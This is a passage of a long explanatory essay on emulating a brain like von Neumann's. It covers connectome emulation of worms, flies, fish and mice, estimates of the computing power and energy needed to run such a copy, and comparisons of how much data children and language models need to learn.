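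The psychologist Randy Gallistel, the best-known defender of a rival view, thinks that brains must store numbers such as distances and durations, and that molecules inside neurons would do this better than the strengths of synapses. In 2014 Fredrik Johansson, Germund Hesslow and colleagues found some support for this in ferrets. They trained single neurons in the cerebellum, a region that helps to time movements, to pause after a certain delay. The timing seemed to come from the cell itself rather than the pattern of signals reaching it.

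That experiment involved delays of a fraction of a second, far shorter than the time a person can remember a theorem. Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed 312 neuroscientists and reported in 2025 that about 70 per cent agreed that neural connections and their strengths are the main basis of long-term memory. But the typical respondent saw only about a 40 per cent chance that a brain could be emulated from well-preserved tissue.

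If Gallistel is right, a copy made from a connectome might lose much of what von Neumann had learned, including his mathematics. It might still have his aptitudes and be able to study the subject again. To copy his memories as well, researchers would have to find out which molecules held them and read those molecules in billions of cells.

### Fitting the model and checking it

The simplest useful model treats a neuron as a single point that adds up its inputs, spikes when the total passes a threshold, and then resets. Even this model has at least hundreds of adjustable numbers, counting its synapses. Researchers adjust these numbers until the model's activity matches their recordings.

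Recordings of neural activity alone usually can't determine all the effects neurons have on one another. If neuron B always spikes just after neuron A, then A may be exciting B, or a third neuron may be driving both. Researchers can find out by switching A on and seeing whether B responds, as Randi and colleagues did in the worm C. elegans, but they can't do this throughout a human brain.

The finished model then has to predict activity that the researchers didn't use to fit it. They can also put it in a simulated body and compare its behaviour with the animal's, or disturb the model and the real brain in the same way and compare the results. The disturbance test is the hardest to pass by accident, because a model that has only learned which neurons tend to spike together will often get the effects wrong.

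Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the website for their report, list five requirements for a minimal brain emulation:

- It includes nearly all of the brain's neurons.
- An accurate map of the synapses constrains its connections.
- It represents different types of cell.
- Its neurons are at least as detailed as the single-point model.
- It runs in time steps short enough to capture spikes.

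The website's threshold for a "whole brain" is 95 per cent of the neurons and of the volume, slightly higher than the full report's.

These requirements don't include learning or neuromodulators, although Schons's own list of what any workable emulation would need includes both. An emulation of von Neumann could therefore meet the minimum and still be unable to form new memories, in which case it would forget the beginning of a long proof before reaching the end.

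### Worms, flies, fish and mice

John White and colleagues published the wiring of the worm *C. elegans* in 1986, after about 15 years of work in which they traced neurons on printed photographs with coloured pens. They found around 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions, but their map combined pieces of several worms. Researchers have since mapped about ten individual worms, but they still haven't recorded the activity of all 300 neurons in a single worm. In 2023 Adam Atanas and colleagues filmed about 60 moving worms for 16 minutes each and recorded the activity of roughly half of each worm's neurons 1.7 times a second.

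The best models of the worm are still limited. BAAIWorm, from 2024, crawls in a realistic zigzag, but its synapses never change, so it can't learn to approach a smell associated with food, as a real worm can. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, Schons acknowledges the frequent criticism that researchers have had the worm's wiring since 1986 and still have no convincing digital worm. This is partly because the worm is unusually hard to record. It twists its body and swings its head so fast that software loses track of the neurons. Its neurons also mostly use graded signals instead of spikes. The failure is a good reason to doubt that wiring alone is enough, but it doesn't show that larger brains will be harder in every way.

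Researchers have mapped the entire brain of an adult fruit fly, which has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues used this map to model the whole brain. Each simulated neuron adds up its inputs from other neurons. An input counts for more if the two neurons share more synapses, and it excites or inhibits depending on the transmitter. When the researchers stimulated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to many of the neurons that respond to sugar in real flies. They also used the model to predict which neurons trigger feeding movements, and confirmed some of these predictions by activating the same neurons in living flies.

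This is probably the best evidence that a good deal about a brain's function can be inferred from its wiring, since the researchers hadn't fitted each neuron to recordings. But most of the simulated brain stayed silent, which never happens in a living fly, and the model couldn't learn. Apart from having nearly identical neurons, it comes close to the minimum standard for an emulation, but it reproduces only a few of the things flies do.

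Shiu's model also had no body. In 2025 Roman Vaxenburg, Srinivas Turaga and colleagues published a detailed virtual fly that walks and flies, but its controller is an artificial network trained to imitate real flies, not a copy of a fly's brain. In 2026 Eon Systems, a company in which Shiu owns shares, showed a version of his brain model steering a simulated body. The map behind his model ends at the neck, so other software has to turn the brain's commands into leg movements. Researchers have since mapped a male fly's brain together with its nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, so a later model could replace some of that software.

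The larval zebrafish has about 100,000 neurons and is easy to film because it is nearly transparent. Researchers from Harvard, Google and the Janelia research campus recorded about 70,000 neurons in one fish as it responded to moving images and other stimuli, then imaged the same fish's brain with an electron microscope. The project has cost more than $10 million since 2019. In 2026, Schons expected the complete wiring diagram to be finished that year. The diagram would let researchers test, for most of one brain, how well they can predict a neuron's activity from its connections.

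Nobody has mapped a whole mouse brain, which has about 70 million neurons. The best data come from the MICrONS project, whose researchers recorded neurons in a mouse's visual cortex while the mouse watched films, then mapped a cubic millimetre of the same tissue, about 0.2 per cent of the brain. The Allen Institute, a Seattle research centre that took part, reports around 200,000 cells, 523 million synapses and 1.6 petabytes of data. About 120,000 of the cells are neurons. Researchers are still proofreading the map.

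A group led by Andreas Tolias trained an artificial network on recordings from mice watching action films (Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute, *Building AI simulations of the human brain*). The network learned to predict how each neuron would respond to a new film. The researchers then applied it to more than 70,000 neurons from MICrONS. It could also predict the neurons' types, positions and connections, and the electron microscope images confirmed these predictions (Stanford Medicine, 2025). The network had never trained on anatomical data (The Debrief).

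The network is a simulation, not an emulation, but its success shows that a neuron's structure and behaviour are closely related, at least in this part of the cortex. Emulating a person would require the reverse inference, from structure to behaviour. That may be harder, since neurons with similar shapes can contain different receptors.

Researchers can also use such models to plan how to disturb activity in a real brain. The Sociable's *Dystopian mind-reading, brain control tech is not imminent* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the Stanford physicist Surya Ganguli described experiments in which researchers used lasers to create patterns of activity in a mouse's brain, making the mouse "hallucinate a particular percept". Ganguli said that they could find a pattern that controls a model and then transfer it to the brain. If this works reliably, it would be a much stricter test of a model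 than predicting responses to films.

In May 2026 the Allen Institute reported that scientists expected full emulations of the fly and the zebrafish in three to eight years, and of a human in a few decades. Schons gives the same range for small animals, but he led the report that the institute was describing, so his estimate isn't independent support.

### Digital twins of living people

A digital twin is a model of a particular individual that its makers keep updating with new measurements. In 2026, a review led by Ruohan Zhang in *Nature Reviews Electrical Engineering* examined how close researchers were to making one of a human brain. According to the University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy*, the review ranks models by how much of the real brain researchers can measure, and how often, instead of by how many neurons they simulate. This seems a better standard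 for a copy. In *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2024), Lu, Du and colleagues simulated as many neurons as a human brain contains, but estimated the wiring from MRI scans, which can't show individual synapses.

Zhang and colleagues consider a full map of a human brain's synapses far beyond what is possible or affordable now. They suggest instead combining detailed maps of small areas, statistics about cell types and circuits elsewhere, and an MRI scan of the whole brain. Their method would fill most of the brain with typical wiring, which might be good enough for studying a disease. In a copy of von Neumann's brain, it would replace much of whatever was unusual with an average.

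Existing digital twins are incomplete even by medical standards. The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem* describes a 2025 survey in which only 18 of 149 studies of medical twins had models that were personal, regularly updated and able to make predictions. It also describes a model of macaque brains that updated itself from electrode recordings in real time and could distinguish waking from anaesthesia, though this is a very coarse distinction. Researchers writing in MedBound Times say that most models of individual human brains perform barely better with the person's own wiring than with a stranger's.

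In November 2026, Stanford University announced a much larger attempt. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that the team plans to collect about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people over five years, or about 140 hours per person, and train an AI model on it. Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) describes ten sets of experiments. In the first set, people will watch and listen to natural scenes, answer questions from memory and describe what they experienced. One scanner will measure blood flow in fine detail, and another will pick up the brain's magnetic fields from moment to moment.

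The Transmitter reports open questions about whether the project is feasible and scientifically useful. It could be very useful for predicting how typical brains respond to everyday scenes, but it is much less promising as a way to copy a mathematician. The project's scans, like other brain scans, will average over thousands of neurons at each point, and the blood flow they measure lags seconds behind the spikes. A model trained on such data might predict which regions would become active when von Neumann read Koopman's paper, but not what he would write next.

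### Copying someone who died long ago

None of this can begin without preserved brain tissue. Von Neumann is buried in Princeton, and his bones or teeth might still contain DNA. His skull would give the approximate volume of his brain, which reveals very little about ability. His papers and letters also survive, as do the recollections of people who knew him.

Any person's genome differs from a standard human one at about 4 or 5 million places, so recording von Neumann's differences would take perhaps tens of millions of bits. Together with his papers, that would be at most about a millionth of the information his synapses could have stored.

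A better method of inference could use what researchers know about human brains in general and rule out brains that would never have written von Neumann's papers, but it couldn't recover the memories that left no trace outside his head. If he never told anyone what he was thinking about on the platform at Aberdeen before Goldstine spoke to him, for example, that thought is lost.

The builders could still start with a generic human emulation, which Schons expects to come first because researchers will have to combine data from many brains. They could adjust its growth to match von Neumann's genes, if they knew how, and teach it from his papers. The result would be a new mind with some of his inherited tendencies and a thorough knowledge of his work. It might be a good mathematician, but any memories it had of his life in Budapest would be invented.

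To make a real copy of an exceptional mind, researchers would need a mathematician who is alive now and willing to have his or her brain preserved within minutes of death.

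## Computing power and energy needed to run the copy

Even with a finished model of a brain like von Neumann's, the builders would need a machine to run it on, and nobody is sure how powerful that machine must be. Computer scientists measure speed in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where an operation is a single step such as an addition or multiplication. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap put the speed needed to emulate a human brain at 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ FLOP/s. The range is so wide mainly because nobody knows how much detail the copy needs.

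### Four ways to estimate the brain's computing power

In 2020 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined a narrower question for Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation. He asked what speed would be enough for a machine to do any mental task a human brain can do, given the right software. He compares this to planning a brick bridge when the only bridge nearby is made of steel. Studying the steel bridge might show that 100,000 bricks are enough, but it won't show the smallest number that would work.

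Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods. The one he trusts most counts the signals between cells. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and he thinks each neuron spikes 0.1 to 1 times a second on average, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes arrive at synapses every second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 floating-point operations to work out the effect of each arrival, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second (FLOP/s). Working out when each neuron spikes takes another 100 to a million FLOP/s per neuron, or 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the whole brain. The weakest assumption is that these figures already cover learning and that the brain's other chemical signals add little to them. Carlsmith mentions a study that used a deep neural network to imitate a single neuron, and at that level of detail the whole brain might need 10²¹ FLOP/s.

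Another method estimates the computing power needed to do the job of one part of the brain, choosing a job computers can already do, and scales up to the whole brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the retina does the equivalent of 10⁹ calculations a second, which implies 10¹² to 10¹⁵ for the whole brain. Newer neural networks that predict the retina's output imply 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰. Carlsmith also applies the method to the visual cortex. One efficient image classifier uses 10⁹ operations per picture, and people can recognise about ten pictures a second, so matching that rate takes 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. If fully matching human performance takes 100 times as much, and the task occupies 0.01 to 0.1 per cent of the brain, the whole brain needs 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Other assumptions give 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷. The method depends on knowing what share of the brain does the task, and Carlsmith calls his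 figures for this "very made-up".

The other two methods are looser. One uses the physics of heat to calculate the most that an ideal computer could do on the brain's power supply, about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. This isn't a strict upper bound, because the brain's operations may be nothing like a computer's. The other method compares how fast brains and computers move information. One version suggests 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less, and another suggests 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Both assume that the balance between moving and processing information is the same in brains as in computers. Carlsmith hadn't checked either version.

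Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match a human brain, and he gives less than a 10 per cent chance that a machine would need more than 10²¹. The same figures should apply to von Neumann, whose brain was probably not much larger than normal. A single Nvidia H100, an AI processor introduced in 2022, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. If Carlsmith's best guess is right, builders have been able to buy fast enough hardware for years but still lack the program to run on it.

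Matching what a brain can do may take far less computing power than emulating its cells. Emulating a pocket calculator transistor by transistor takes an enormous number of steps for every sum, but a one-line program gives the same answers. Similarly, a machine that only has to prove von Neumann's theorems can skip any neural activity that didn't affect his proofs, though a copy of the man himself could leave out much less.

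### Scaling up from a mouse

For the cost of emulating cells, a reasonable starting point is a set of figures that Zanichelli and colleagues give for the mouse. They consider both single-point neurons and neurons divided into five compartments, which can capture some of what happens in the dendrites. A mouse neuron then needs 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. With 86 billion such neurons, a human brain would need

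speed: 86 × 10⁹ × (0.3 to 4) × 10⁶ ≈ 2.6 × 10¹⁶ to 3.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

memory: 86 × 10⁹ × (15 to 30) × 10³ ≈ 1.3 to 2.6 × 10¹⁵ bytes, or 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes

Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra processor has 288 gigabytes of memory, so it would take about 4,500 to 9,000 of them to hold the model. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, 26 to 344 processors could do the arithmetic, so the builders would need nearly all of the processors only for their memory. El Capitan, an American supercomputer with 5.4 petabytes of fast memory and a speed of 1.74 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, could hold the whole model.

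Human neurons probably need more memory than mouse neurons. Those in the cortex have longer dendrites, with room for more synapses, and Zanichelli and colleagues note that synapses often account for most of the computing required. If a human brain has 10¹⁵ synapses, the average neuron has about 11,600. Storing one four-byte number per synapse takes 47 kilobytes per neuron, which is above the top of the mouse range. The whole brain would need 4 petabytes, or about 14,000 processors. The mouse figures also leave out long-term learning, neuromodulators and glia, all of which would take more memory.

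Builders could save some space by storing each synapse's strength less precisely. *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025), a review of brain-inspired computing, uses an estimate that a synapse's strength carries only 4.7 bits of information, or about 26 distinguishable values. All the strengths in a brain would then fit into 59 to 590 terabytes. But the computer also has to store where each synapse leads. It takes 37 bits to identify one neuron among 86 billion (2³⁷ is about 137 billion), so without compression the addresses would take up much more space than the strengths.

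### Moving the data

Even a machine with enough memory might be very slow, because a processor can't use data until it arrives from memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of main memory and can read at most 3.3 terabytes a second, so it needs about 0.024 seconds to read its whole memory once. Many brain simulations update every neuron and synapse each 0.1 milliseconds, or 10,000 times per simulated second. If the simulation filled the H100's memory, each simulated second would take at least 240 seconds, so it would run at least 240 times slower than a living brain, however fast the chip did arithmetic.

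Builders can avoid much of this computation by updating a synapse only when a spike reaches it. Zanichelli and colleagues think such event-driven methods could reduce the computation by a few orders of magnitude. Their mouse figures are presumably already based on a method like this, since 4 million FLOP/s per neuron allows only 400 operations in each 0.1-millisecond step, too few to update thousands of synapses.

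Computers have difficulty delivering spikes efficiently, though. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) measured the traffic in a simulation with as many neurons as a human brain. The average message was only 357 bytes, while network links usually need packets of several kilobytes to reach full speed. Sent separately, messages of that size would use about 4 per cent of a link's capacity. Each process also had to send its spikes to an average of about 19,000 others.

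The team reduced the problem by bundling messages going in the same direction. Because a spike takes time to travel along a nerve fibre, the computer could also send many messages before they were due. Even so, the simulation ran at 2.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, about 1 per cent of the processors' theoretical maximum of 2.2 × 10¹⁸.

Faster processors alone won't be enough to run the copy. Zanichelli and colleagues report that every two years, peak computing speed has tripled, while memory speed has grown 1.6 times and the speed of links between chips 1.4 times. Over ten years, that makes processors about 240 times faster, but memory only about 10 times faster and the links about 5 times.

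### The largest simulations so far

In 2025 Rin Kuriyama, Tadashi Yamazaki and colleagues simulated the entire cortex of a mouse on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer. Their model had 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses and ran on 145,728 nodes. It took up to 32 seconds to simulate one second of brain activity.

These neurons had branches and ion channels, so simulating them took much more computation than simulating single points. Feng and colleagues report that the Fugaku simulation ran at an estimated 7.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. At 32 seconds of computing per simulated second, that is about 2.6 × 10¹⁰ operations per neuron per simulated second, or 6,500 times the highest of the mouse figures above. Simulating 86 billion neurons in the same detail and in real time would take about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, more than a thousand times the speed of El Capitan. Better software could presumably reduce this,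 but probably not to anywhere close to the figure for simple neurons.

Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025), a group from the Jülich Research Centre in Germany and the University of Cagliari in Italy, aimed for larger networks instead, with much simpler neurons. In *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, they estimate that their software could run 20 billion neurons, roughly the number in the human cortex, and 100 trillion synapses on JUPITER, Jülich's new supercomputer. But their largest actual runs used 1,024 processors on an Italian machine, enough for about 230 million neurons. To estimate the memory needed for larger networks, they had four processors each build their share of a network, without building the rest or simulating any activity. The same software took about 15 seconds to simulate one second of a more realistic model, which had 4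 million neurons and represented small patches of 32 areas of a monkey's visual cortex.

Older simulations were slower. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) lists one of 1.86 billion neurons in which the Japanese K computer took 41 minutes to simulate one second. At that speed, four hours of thought would take nearly 14 months.

Feng and colleagues have already simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on a Chinese supercomputer called LineShine. Their paper does not compare the simulation's speed with that of a living brain. The simulation is the size of a complete human brain, but it does not reproduce any particular person's wiring. The researchers used MRI scans to decide how many neurons to put in each small block of the brain and how strongly to connect the blocks. Within those limits, the computer chose the connections and their strengths at random, and both stayed fixed. The results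 shown are spike patterns from 5,638 neurons, which were steadier in a model of a healthy brain than in a model of an epileptic one.

The random wiring also saved memory. Instead of storing every synapse, the program stored the procedure for generating its random numbers and recomputed the same synapses whenever it needed them. In a test on part of the brain, this and a more compact index cut memory use to 22 per cent. A copy of von Neumann couldn't save memory this way, because no short procedure would reproduce the synapses he built up over 53 years. So although LineShine can run a brain-sized network, it might have trouble simulating a real brain of the same size.

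### How much energy a copy would use

A human brain uses about 20 watts. Over von Neumann's 53 years, that comes to about 9.3 megawatt-hours (20 watts × 53 years × 8,766 hours per year), less than the electricity an average American home uses in a year.

If each of the 4,500 to 9,000 processors in the mouse-based example draws one kilowatt, which is a little low for the newest ones, the machine needs 4.5 to 9 megawatts. In one or two hours, it would use as much energy as von Neumann's brain used in his life. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost $450 to $900 an hour. The machine itself would cost more, since Zanichelli and colleagues put the typical cost of a large supercomputer at $600 million. If it ran a hundred times slower than a brain, each hour of thought would take a hundred times as much electricity.

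AI systems that only have to produce useful results are much more energy-efficient. Olin-Ammentorp calculates that a person who speaks 200 words a minute with a 20-watt brain uses 6 joules per word, and that language models on current processors typically use less. In August 2025 Google estimated that a typical text request to its Gemini assistant took 0.24 watt-hours, which would run a brain for 43 seconds, less time than many people would need to write a decent answer. The comparison favors the machine because it leaves out the energy used to train the model but counts all of the brain's energy, some of which goes to seeing, hearing and keeping the body alive.

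The low figure for language models also depends on batching, or handling many requests at once. The processor has to load the model's stored numbers from memory at each step, but it can use them for every request in the batch. Olin-Ammentorp models the energy per token (a word or part of a word) as (*mb* + *k*)/*b*, where *b* is the number of requests, *k* is the energy needed to load the model and *m* is the extra energy for each request. If *k* is 10 joules and *m* is 0.1, a single request uses 10.1 joules per token, but 100 requests handled together use only 0.2 joules per token. A brain is efficient while working on one thing. A single copy of von Neumann would get no benefit from batching, and a group of copies would benefit only until each learned something different, because they would then no longer share the same synapses.

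The energy a language model needs to prove a theorem depends on how many words it writes before it finds the proof, as well as on the energy it uses per word. If von Neumann spent 100 hours on a proof, his brain used 2 kilowatt-hours. At 6 joules a word, a language model could write 1.2 million words with the same energy, so it would be more efficient than he was only if it found the proof in fewer words than that.

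### The Landauer limit

Physics sets a minimum energy for some kinds of computing. Von Neumann suggested in a 1949 lecture that every elementary step must cost a certain amount. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that the unavoidable cost comes from erasing information. Before a computer erases a bit, the bit may be 0 or 1, and afterwards it is always 0. The information about which it was can't simply vanish, so it ends up in the surroundings as heat. The minimum is *kT* ln 2, where *T* is the absolute temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. At body temperature, this is

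1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit.

A computer running on 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. Carlsmith's upper figure of 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s assumes that each operation erases one bit. That figure drops to about 10²¹ if each operation erases eight bits, and to 10¹⁹ for today's multiplier designs, which erase many more.

The limit doesn't prevent anyone from running a copy, since the copy could use more than 20 watts. The machine in the mouse-based example would use at least 2.6 × 10⁻¹¹ joules per operation, around a billion times the minimum for erasing eight bits, so engineers could make present computers much more efficient before reaching the limit. In theory, a computer could get below the limit by hardly ever erasing anything, but nobody has built a practical machine that does this.

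### Thagard's argument from energy

The philosopher Paul Thagard argued in 2022 that energy undermines the idea that minds could run on different materials. He reasoned that any real information processing needs energy, and that how much it needs and how it gets it depend on what the processor is made of. Neurons evolved under strict limits on how much food an animal could find, and computers that run large neural networks use far more power for similar work.

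Thagard is right that every real thinker needs energy and that an abstract description of a program leaves this out. But his premises only show that the amount of energy needed depends on the material. A machine that used 9 megawatts to prove the mean ergodic theorem would still have proved it, so a machine can need far more power than a brain and still be equally able.

His argument gets stronger as the cost rises, because at some point a machine is too expensive for anyone ever to run. How soon the copy reaches that point depends on how much detail it needs. El Capitan reaches 1.74 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s on the standard test for ranking supercomputers and draws about 30 megawatts. The table shows how much power equally efficient machines would need for the arithmetic alone.

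| What the machine has to do | Speed (FLOP/s) | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Match the brain's work, on Carlsmith's best guess | 10¹⁵ | 17 kilowatts |
| Simulate simple neurons, as in the mouse-based example | 2.6 × 10¹⁶ to 3.4 × 10¹⁷ | 0.4 to 6 megawatts |
| Simulate neurons in as much detail as the Fugaku model | 2 × 10²¹ | about 40 gigawatts |
| Reach the top of Sandberg and Bostrom's range | 10³⁰ | 2 × 10¹⁹ watts |

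A large office building can easily supply 17 kilowatts. Forty gigawatts is the output of about 40 nuclear reactors, which is possible but unreasonable for running one person's mind. The last figure is about a hundred times all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. If a copy needed that much detail, as some who stress the brain's chemistry suspect, an ordinary computer could run von Neumann's mind only in principle. Thagard's conclusion would then be close to the truth in practice, at least for computers like today's. The conclusion is much weaker for a machine that only has to do von Neumann's work.

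### How close the brain is to the practical limits

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and computer hardware, made a different argument about energy in 2022. He argued that the brain is already nearly as energy-efficient as any ordinary computer of its size and speed could be, so a machine that did the same calculations would save little or no energy. He doesn't deny that a machine could think.

He estimates that reliably sending one bit along a nanometre of wire takes about 10⁻¹⁹ joules, whether the wire is copper or a nerve fibre. The brain has about a million kilometres of fibres, or 10¹⁸ nanometres, and each carries about 10 bits a second, so signalling needs at least 10¹⁸ × 10 × 10⁻¹⁹ = 1 watt. He then treats each use of a synapse as a multiplication with about 8 bits of precision. Because individual charged particles move unpredictably, a synapse needs around 100,000 of them to be that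 precise, which takes about 10⁻¹⁵ joules per use. At 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ uses a second, the synapses need another 0.1 to 1 watt. The total is 1 to 2 watts. The brain uses 10 to 20 times that, including the energy that keeps its cells alive.

Cannell's figure for the minimum energy used by wires is doubtful. An ordinary network cable can carry 10 billion bits a second in each direction over 100 metres, using 2 to 5 watts at each end. That is 2 to 5 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit per nanometre, 20 to 50 times less than his minimum. His figure may still be roughly right for something as compact as a brain, since wires that thick would never fit inside a skull, but a machine that fills a building doesn't have to be that compact.

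A more serious problem is that Cannell's limits apply only to a machine that does the same calculations as the brain. A different procedure might reach the same results with far fewer. If von Neumann really divided one eight-digit number by another in his head, his brain used 20 joules for each second it took. A modern chip can do the same division with less than a millionth of a joule. Cannell accepts that brains are inefficient at this kind of arithmetic, which they didn't evolve to do, but he thinks they are much harder to beat at tasks like vision. Nobody knows whether finding a proof is more like arithmetic or vision.

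Cannell doesn't think any of this rules out an artificial mind. He estimated that about 1,000 of the graphics processors available at the time could run a neural network as large as a brain, if anyone knew how to design it. The same processors could run about 1,000 copies at once, using a kilowatt or less per copy, but only while the copies share the same connections, because this relies on batching.

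### Brain-inspired chips

Cannell also explains that ordinary processors waste so much energy running a brain-sized network because they keep the connection strengths in memory a few centimetres from the circuits that use them. At his figure for the energy used by wires, moving 10¹⁵ bits over 3 centimetres takes 3,000 joules, so doing it 100 times a second takes 300 kilowatts. In a brain, each strength stays at its synapse and only the neurons' signals have to travel, so about 10,000 times less information moves, which would reduce the power to 30 watts.

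Neuromorphic chips, which copy some features of the brain's design, use the same idea. They place memory next to the circuits that do the computing, and most compute only when a spike arrives. IBM's 2014 TrueNorth chip had a million artificial neurons and 256 million synapses. Hala Point, which Intel delivered to Sandia National Laboratories in 2024, has 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses and draws at most 2,600 watts.

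Seventy-five Hala Points would have as many neurons as a human brain and use less than 200 kilowatts. But Hala Point has only about 110 synapses per neuron, compared with at least a thousand in a human brain. About 780 Hala Points would be needed to provide 100 trillion synapses, and they would use up to 2 megawatts. That is less than half the lowest figure for ordinary processors in the mouse-based example, but 100,000 times what a brain uses.

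These chips also work best with simple neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that more detailed models, in which the voltage changes continuously, are hard to run event by event, and that much of the saving disappears when many densely connected neurons spike often. If von Neumann's ability depended on processes inside his dendrites, the copy's builders might have to choose between an efficient chip that left those processes out and an ordinary supercomputer that could include them.

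Olin-Ammentorp thinks designers of such chips should worry less about energy per calculation, because ordinary chips are catching up. He estimates that the brain performs 3.5 to 35 trillion synaptic operations per second for each watt. In a survey of 170 AI processors, most were below the bottom of that range, but some that use 4-bit or 8-bit numbers were near or above it, and he thinks the gap may close within a decade. Memory is much further behind. The processor with the most memory could store 288 gigabytes, between 1/2,000 and 1/200 of his estimate for the brain's synapses.

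## How much a mind learns and produces from what it is given

Learning takes data as well as electricity and hardware. Sample efficiency is how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. Two learners could use the same power and reach the same level, yet one might need ten thousand times as many books. People often say that brains are still far more sample-efficient than computers, but how much more depends on what counts as data.

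### Words heard and read

*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) reports that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, including speech they only overhear. That makes 24 to 84 million by the age of 12. BabyLM is a yearly competition to train language models on no more words than a child hears, and its organisers round the figure up to 100 million.

At the same rate, a person has heard 40 to 140 million words by the age of 20. Reading for an hour a day from the age of ten, at 250 words a minute, adds about 55 million. A round figure of 200 million is therefore somewhat high for an ordinary adult, though von Neumann may well have exceeded it.

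Warstadt and colleagues say that language models typically need 1,000 to 10,000 times as many words as a child. Their main example is a model from 2023, and the gap has since grown. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens. If a word takes two tokens on average, as Olin-Ammentorp assumes, that is 18 trillion words, or 90,000 times the adult's 200 million.

A count of the words a person hears leaves out the words he says to himself. *The Missing Half of Language Learning in Current Developmental Language Models* distinguishes between language that a learner receives from outside and language that the learner generates. Talking to himself gives a child more practice than the count suggests, but it can't teach him a word he has never encountered.

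### Everything the senses deliver

If sensory input counts, a 20-year-old has received up to about 100 times as much data as the model. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, calculate that the million nerve fibres leaving each eye can carry at most about 100 million bits a second. Someone who is awake for 16 hours a day has about 420 million waking seconds by the age of 20, so two eyes could deliver up to 8.4 × 10¹⁶ bits, or about 10 petabytes. The model's 18 trillion words, at six characters each, take up about 108 terabytes. The adult's total would be 16 times larger if it were measured at the eye's cone cells, before the retina compresses the signal.

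Most of this data is repetitive, since looking at the same wall for an hour provides very little new information. Learning mathematics also seems to require little of it. Nicholas Saunderson went blind at about the age of one and became professor of mathematics at Cambridge in 1711.

One can also count only what a person absorbs. Zheng and Meister estimate this at about 10 bits a second, which comes to 4.2 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, by the age of 20. If each character carries one bit, the model's text contains about 26,000 times as much.

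| What counts as data | Person by age 20 | Model trained on 36 trillion tokens | Who gets more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 200 million | 18 trillion | The model, 90,000 times |
| Raw data from the eyes, or raw text | up to 10 petabytes | 108 terabytes | The person, up to 100 times |
| Information absorbed, or information in the text | 0.5 gigabytes | 13.5 terabytes | The model, 26,000 times |

The first and last rows are probably better guides for mathematics, because people learn it mostly from words and symbols. A robot learning to cross a crowded room would be closer to the middle row.

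### Whether evolution counts as training

Perhaps people learn quickly because much of the learning already happened during evolution. If every ancestor's life counts as training data, a newborn starts with hundreds of millions of years of it, far more than any machine has had.

But very little of that experience can reach the child directly, because it has to pass through the genome, which holds only 6 billion bits, or about 0.8 gigabytes. A language model with 100 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) takes up 100 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. Evolution may have given people a very good way of learning and some useful expectations about objects and other people, but it can't have given them a large store of facts.

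This hardly matters for someone copying a brain, because the copy would include whatever evolution supplied. Someone designing a new mind would have to rediscover it or make up for its absence with more data.

### Machines trained on a child's share

Experiments suggest that machines can learn much more than they usually do from the amount of language a child receives. In the first BabyLM competition, in 2023, the best models trained on 100 million words or fewer and beat Llama 2, which had trained on trillions, on the competition's tests. The winners improved the network's design and training. Many other teams gave their models easy sentences first, as parents do, but mostly gained little.

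The tests were narrower than they sound, though. *The Limitations of Large Language Models for Understanding Human Language and Cognition* notes that even the best entries failed at basic questions, which children can understand and ask by age two. The models also hadn't shown that they could write freely.

Their makers could also train them on the same words as many times as they liked. In 2024, entries that used more computation tended to score higher, so the organisers now allow only about ten passes through the data. In *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, Gul, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) think that children don't get hundreds of repetitions of everything they hear. The organisers still don't limit computation, partly because some estimates suggest that the entries use less of it than a child's brain does.

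Teams keep finding better methods within these rules. Many models learn by predicting hidden words. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) reports that the training program for the 2025 winner among models limited to 10 million words changed which words it hid as training went on.

Pictures and conversation haven't helped models much so far, even though children see things and get answers from adults as they learn. Gul and colleagues report that no entry using feedback from another model beat the best text-only entries, and none using pictures beat the organisers' own baseline models. There were few such entries, so this is weak evidence that pictures and conversation are useless.

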